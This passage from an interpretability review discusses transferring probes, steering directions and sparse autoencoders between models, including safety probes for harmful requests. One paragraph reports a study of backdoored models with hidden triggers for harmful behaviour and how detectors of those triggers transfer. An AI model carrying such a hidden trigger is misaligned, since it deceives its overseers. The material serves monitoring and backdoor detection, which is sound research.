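Saurez and colleagues also use their theorem to derive a way to build probes without labelled examples. If the concept "France" has a fixed direction, the activations for the word "France" should point along it and so help identify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, such directions classified descriptions of six kinds of animal with 84% accuracy, descriptions of five countries with 83%, and sentences expressing six emotions with 52%. GPT-2 small reached only 25% on the animals, where guessing gives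 17%. These figures are for the best attention head in each model, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so choosing the best one may have inflated the accuracy.

### Rotating directions from one model into another

Researchers could also use words to translate between models, since most language models share thousands of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) tested this on 23 language models and 19 vision transformers, among others. The vision transformers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, without any training on text.

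For each word t, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

v_t = Jᵀu_t.

Here u_t contains the readout's weights for the word, and J describes how the final activations respond to small changes at the chosen layer, averaged over many texts. For an image classifier, class names replace the words. The calculation resembles the gradient in TCAV but gives one direction for all inputs instead of one per picture. It requires access to the weights and some ordinary text or images (256 short passages for most of the language models and 1,000 pictures for the vision transformers), but no labelled examples of a concept.

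Murphy and Brostow then looked for the rotation that best matches one model's directions to the other's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, and here it may include a reflection. This could make an old probe work on a new network. The toy probe for "striped" had weights (2, −1) and failed on a second network that stored the same two activations in the opposite order. Suppose two other concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original network, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second. The map that matches both pairs swaps the coordinates, so it turns the probe's weights into (−1, 2). Picture A has activations (1, 3) in the second network and scores −1 + 6 − 1 = 4, the same as in the original network.

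The researchers tested each rotation by steering with words or classes that they had not used to fit it:

| From and to | Fitted on | Tested on | Effect of the rotated direction | Effect of the receiving model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models | 6,000 words | 300 words | Word ranked first in 95.5% of tests | 98.2% |
| Language model to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images | 1,446 words | 12 kinds of object | Model names the new object in 87% of tests | 99% |
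| Language model to SDXL, an image generator | 6,980 words | 40 kinds of object | Generator draws the new object in 55% of images | 89% |
| Language model to vision transformer | 582–588 class names | 120 classes | Class score rises by 3.10 relative to the others | 13.5 |
| Vision transformer to language model | 582–588 class names | 120 classes | Class name's score rises by 3.11 relative to the others | 15.7 |

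Directions rotated from one language model into another also had side effects similar to those of the receiving model's own directions. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". At middle depth, the two sets of side effects, measured on about 2,500 other words, had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.85 for a linear map that could also stretch and skew the space, and at most zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs.

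Transfer between text and images is much weaker. It had some effect both ways in all 437 pairs of a language model and a vision transformer, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the rise in a class's score also appeared in closely related classes. The intended class's score rose more than that of every related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Language models and image classifiers therefore seem to share a rough arrangement of concepts, but it isn't precise enough for a transferred direction to replace one built for the new model. Qwen3-VL and SDXL did better, but both had learned from images paired with text.

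The method also needs the two models to have corresponding outputs. DINO networks learn from unlabelled images and have no named outputs. When the researchers attached linear probes to supply class names, the resulting directions agreed less with those of language models than did directions from a baseline with randomised layers. AlphaZero outputs chess moves, so there is no obvious list of shared words for fitting a rotation between it and a language model.

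Murphy and Brostow did not move any trained probes. Their directions describe what changes a model's output, and the best directions for steering and for detection often differ. There is still a mathematical reason to think that the approach could work for probes. If a second network stores Mz wherever the first stores z, the old probe's score is

w·z = (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mz),

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The directions v_t have to change by the same rule, so a map fitted to them is of the right kind for probe weights too. A direct test would rotate a sentiment or truth probe into another model and measure its AUROC there. Concepts that no single word expresses, such as awareness of being tested, would be a harder case.

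### Reusing a probe on a fine-tuned model

Rotation may be unnecessary if the new model was fine-tuned from the old one, because it starts from the old model's weights and its activations begin in the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by further training on 800,000 examples curated with that stronger model.

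The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, for example, while the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt that he had left out of training. He also measured the angle between the base model's and the successor's directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one:

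| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Distilled model: AUROC and angle | Chat model: AUROC and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 35° | 0.872, 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 35° | 0.925, 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 31° | 0.926, 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 31° | 0.938, 17° |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models. Comparing them with probes retrained on each successor is a better way to measure the accuracy lost by reusing probes. The retrained probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in all eight cases.

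A rotation of 35° should do little harm. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The best probe then has an AUROC of 0.92. Rotating the probe by an angle θ multiplies the separation it can detect by cos θ. At 30°, the AUROC is 0.89. At 68°, the average angle that Noël found after changing only the wording of a prompt, it would be 0.70, and beyond 90° the probe would rank the classes the wrong way round. Tsatsos found that the probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than expected from the angles. Some of the rotation may lie in directions that do not affect the probe's scores.

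Tsatsos built 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one based on whether a prompt begins with "How". During distillation, these rotated about as much as the safety-related directions, so the rotation seems to be part of a general change in the activations. The size of the rotation did not reliably predict whether a particular probe still worked.

Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. On OR-Bench, another benchmark, the base models' probes had AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier given only the text scored 0.64, compared with 0.73 on XSTest. A probe cut-off set to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A reused safety probe therefore needs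 a new cut-off even when its direction still works, as the vision probes did on new kinds of image.

Sharing a base model appears to matter for transfer. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Directions that detected the trigger carried over between models with different hidden goals but the same base model, but not between different base models.

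### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Retraining a linear probe takes little computing once the labelled examples exist. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more, so reusing one saves more. According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues applied autoencoders from base models to the corresponding chat models in a 2024 study. On Mistral-7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a new one. On the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the activations poorly.

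Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested reuse after pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, choosing those that had small values or received weak inputs. They then compared the original autoencoders with new ones trained on the pruned models. These are the shares of variation in the activations that each autoencoder explained at layer 12 of Gemma:

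| Activations | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| Feed-forward output | 63.1% | 75.0% |
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% |

The original autoencoder needs no new data and was almost as good as the retrained one on the residual stream. Removing a quarter of the autoencoder's own weights changed these figures by less than one percentage point.

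Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features still match concepts, so the researchers also tried to use them to change single facts, such as the country a city belongs to, without affecting other facts. For the feed-forward output, the original autoencoder scored 0.55 on the country example and the retrained one only 0.19. An autoencoder trained on the pruned model itself should not do so much worse, so the retrained ones may be a weak standard of comparison. The feed-forward results are also inconsistent. The pruned model's prediction error without any autoencoder should be the same in every comparison, but it is listed as 5.06 in the comparison for the original autoencoder and 3.13 in the others. The residual stream results don't have this problem. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantisation, which stores weights with less precision, and leave it to future work.

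### State-space models

Pruned and fine-tuned models keep the transformer's layout. A survey by Barez and colleagues notes that researchers have developed and tested most current interpretability methods on transformers that generate text one token at a time, and that it is unclear how much carries over to other architectures.

State-space models such as Mamba are the best-known alternative to transformers for text. A transformer can access every earlier token, while Mamba compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Mamba also has a residual stream, on which researchers can train linear probes in the usual way. They have less experience probing the state. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), Mamba networks learned to recall pairs of items. Their raw states showed no clear pattern, but projecting them onto the vocabulary made the stored pairs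 visible. As in Othello, whether people could recognise the information depended on the choice of coordinates. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) also studies this state, but with autoencoders instead of labelled probes.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the two designs learn the same features. They trained an autoencoder on Mamba-130m, took an existing one for the transformer Pythia-70m, and ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap:

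overlap = tokens where both features are active / tokens where at least one is active.

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a Pythia feature. But they count any overlap above 0.35 as strong, a cut-off they chose after seeing that all the best matches lay between 0.23 and 0.41. Features with unrelated meanings can overlap this much if they are active often enough. If a Mamba feature is active on 40% of tokens and a Pythia feature is active on all of them, their overlap is 0.4 whatever either one represents. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a baseline from random pairs of features. Without one, their result is very weak evidence that concepts carry over from transformers to Mamba.

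Older recurrent networks, which also carry a state from one step to the next, offer more direct evidence. Ravichander and colleagues decoded verb tense from them, and Mincu and colleagues built concept vectors for a recurrent network that read health records. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering and some other transformer methods to current state-space models with varying success. They describe it as an open question how these models store and update information.

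### Convolutional, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Concept vectors were first used in convolutional networks, and it is an open question whether the directions in those networks match those in transformers. Murphy and Brostow found some agreement in video classifiers. They used rotations to move directions between transformers and a purely convolutional network, fitting the rotations on 318 human actions and testing them on 80 others. On average, the receiving network's top prediction was the intended action for roughly half to two-thirds of the clips, compared with at most 0.2% when the rotations were fitted on shuffled pairs. All these networks were trained on the same labelled videos, which makes agreement easier than between text and images.

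Diffusion models start from noise and improve a whole image or text over many steps. A researcher has to choose a step as well as a layer, and a direction that works when the image is mostly noise may not work when it is nearly finished. Murphy and Brostow's results with SDXL, a diffusion model, don't settle this, because they changed the output of its text encoders, not the part that removes noise. Barez and colleagues say that research on the internal representations of diffusion models has begun but that understanding is still lacking. They add that methods built around a single next token don't suit diffusion language models, which produce several tokens at once.

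Mixture-of-experts models are closer to ordinary transformers. They replace each large feed-forward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The residual stream still runs through the whole network, so researchers can train linear probes on it as before. Interventions are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that changing the activations at one layer can make later routers choose different experts. The output may then change because of the concept or because of the new route. A probe on a single expert would be limited to activations from the tokens that the router sends there.

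### Probing a model before it reasons

A direct test of probes on a mixture-of-experts model also shows what happens when a model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using only its activations just before it began to respond. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. An answer counted as correct if the most common of five attempts was right. These are the average results on three sets of mathematics problems:

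| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, word counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's performance fell as the model improved, and at high effort the nonlinear probe beat it by 0.12. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the representation so that information about success is still present but harder to separate linearly.

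Their other results don't support this well. When the probes had to predict the share of attempts that succeed, the linear probe's rank correlation with the true share at high effort was 0.40, and the nonlinear probe's was only 0.11. On programming problems at high effort, the nonlinear probe also had a lower AUROC, 0.64 compared with 0.69 for the linear probe. The 0.12 lead may depend on very few problems. One of the three sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 28 of them at high effort. With only two failures, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes that set's AUROC by 0.5, and changes the average by 0.17 if the three sets count equally.

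The decline of the linear probe is more consistent, and it may have a simpler cause than a new encoding. The probe reads the activations before the model starts reasoning. At low effort, success depends largely on how hard the problem is, which the model can estimate from the question. At high effort, it depends more on what happens during a long chain of reasoning, which those activations can't yet contain. Linear probes trained to predict how difficult students found the same kind of problem support this explanation. Their rank correlation was 0.84 at low effort and 0.83 at high effort, so longer reasoning didn't make the activations harder to read in general.

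The concept "this model will solve the problem" also differs from those in the earlier experiments because its value can depend on the model and the reasoning effort as well as the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the cheapest model likely to solve it, which matched the best model's accuracy on one set of problems at about 70% lower cost. They had to train a separate probe for every model, and a rotation between models could not have replaced the new labels.
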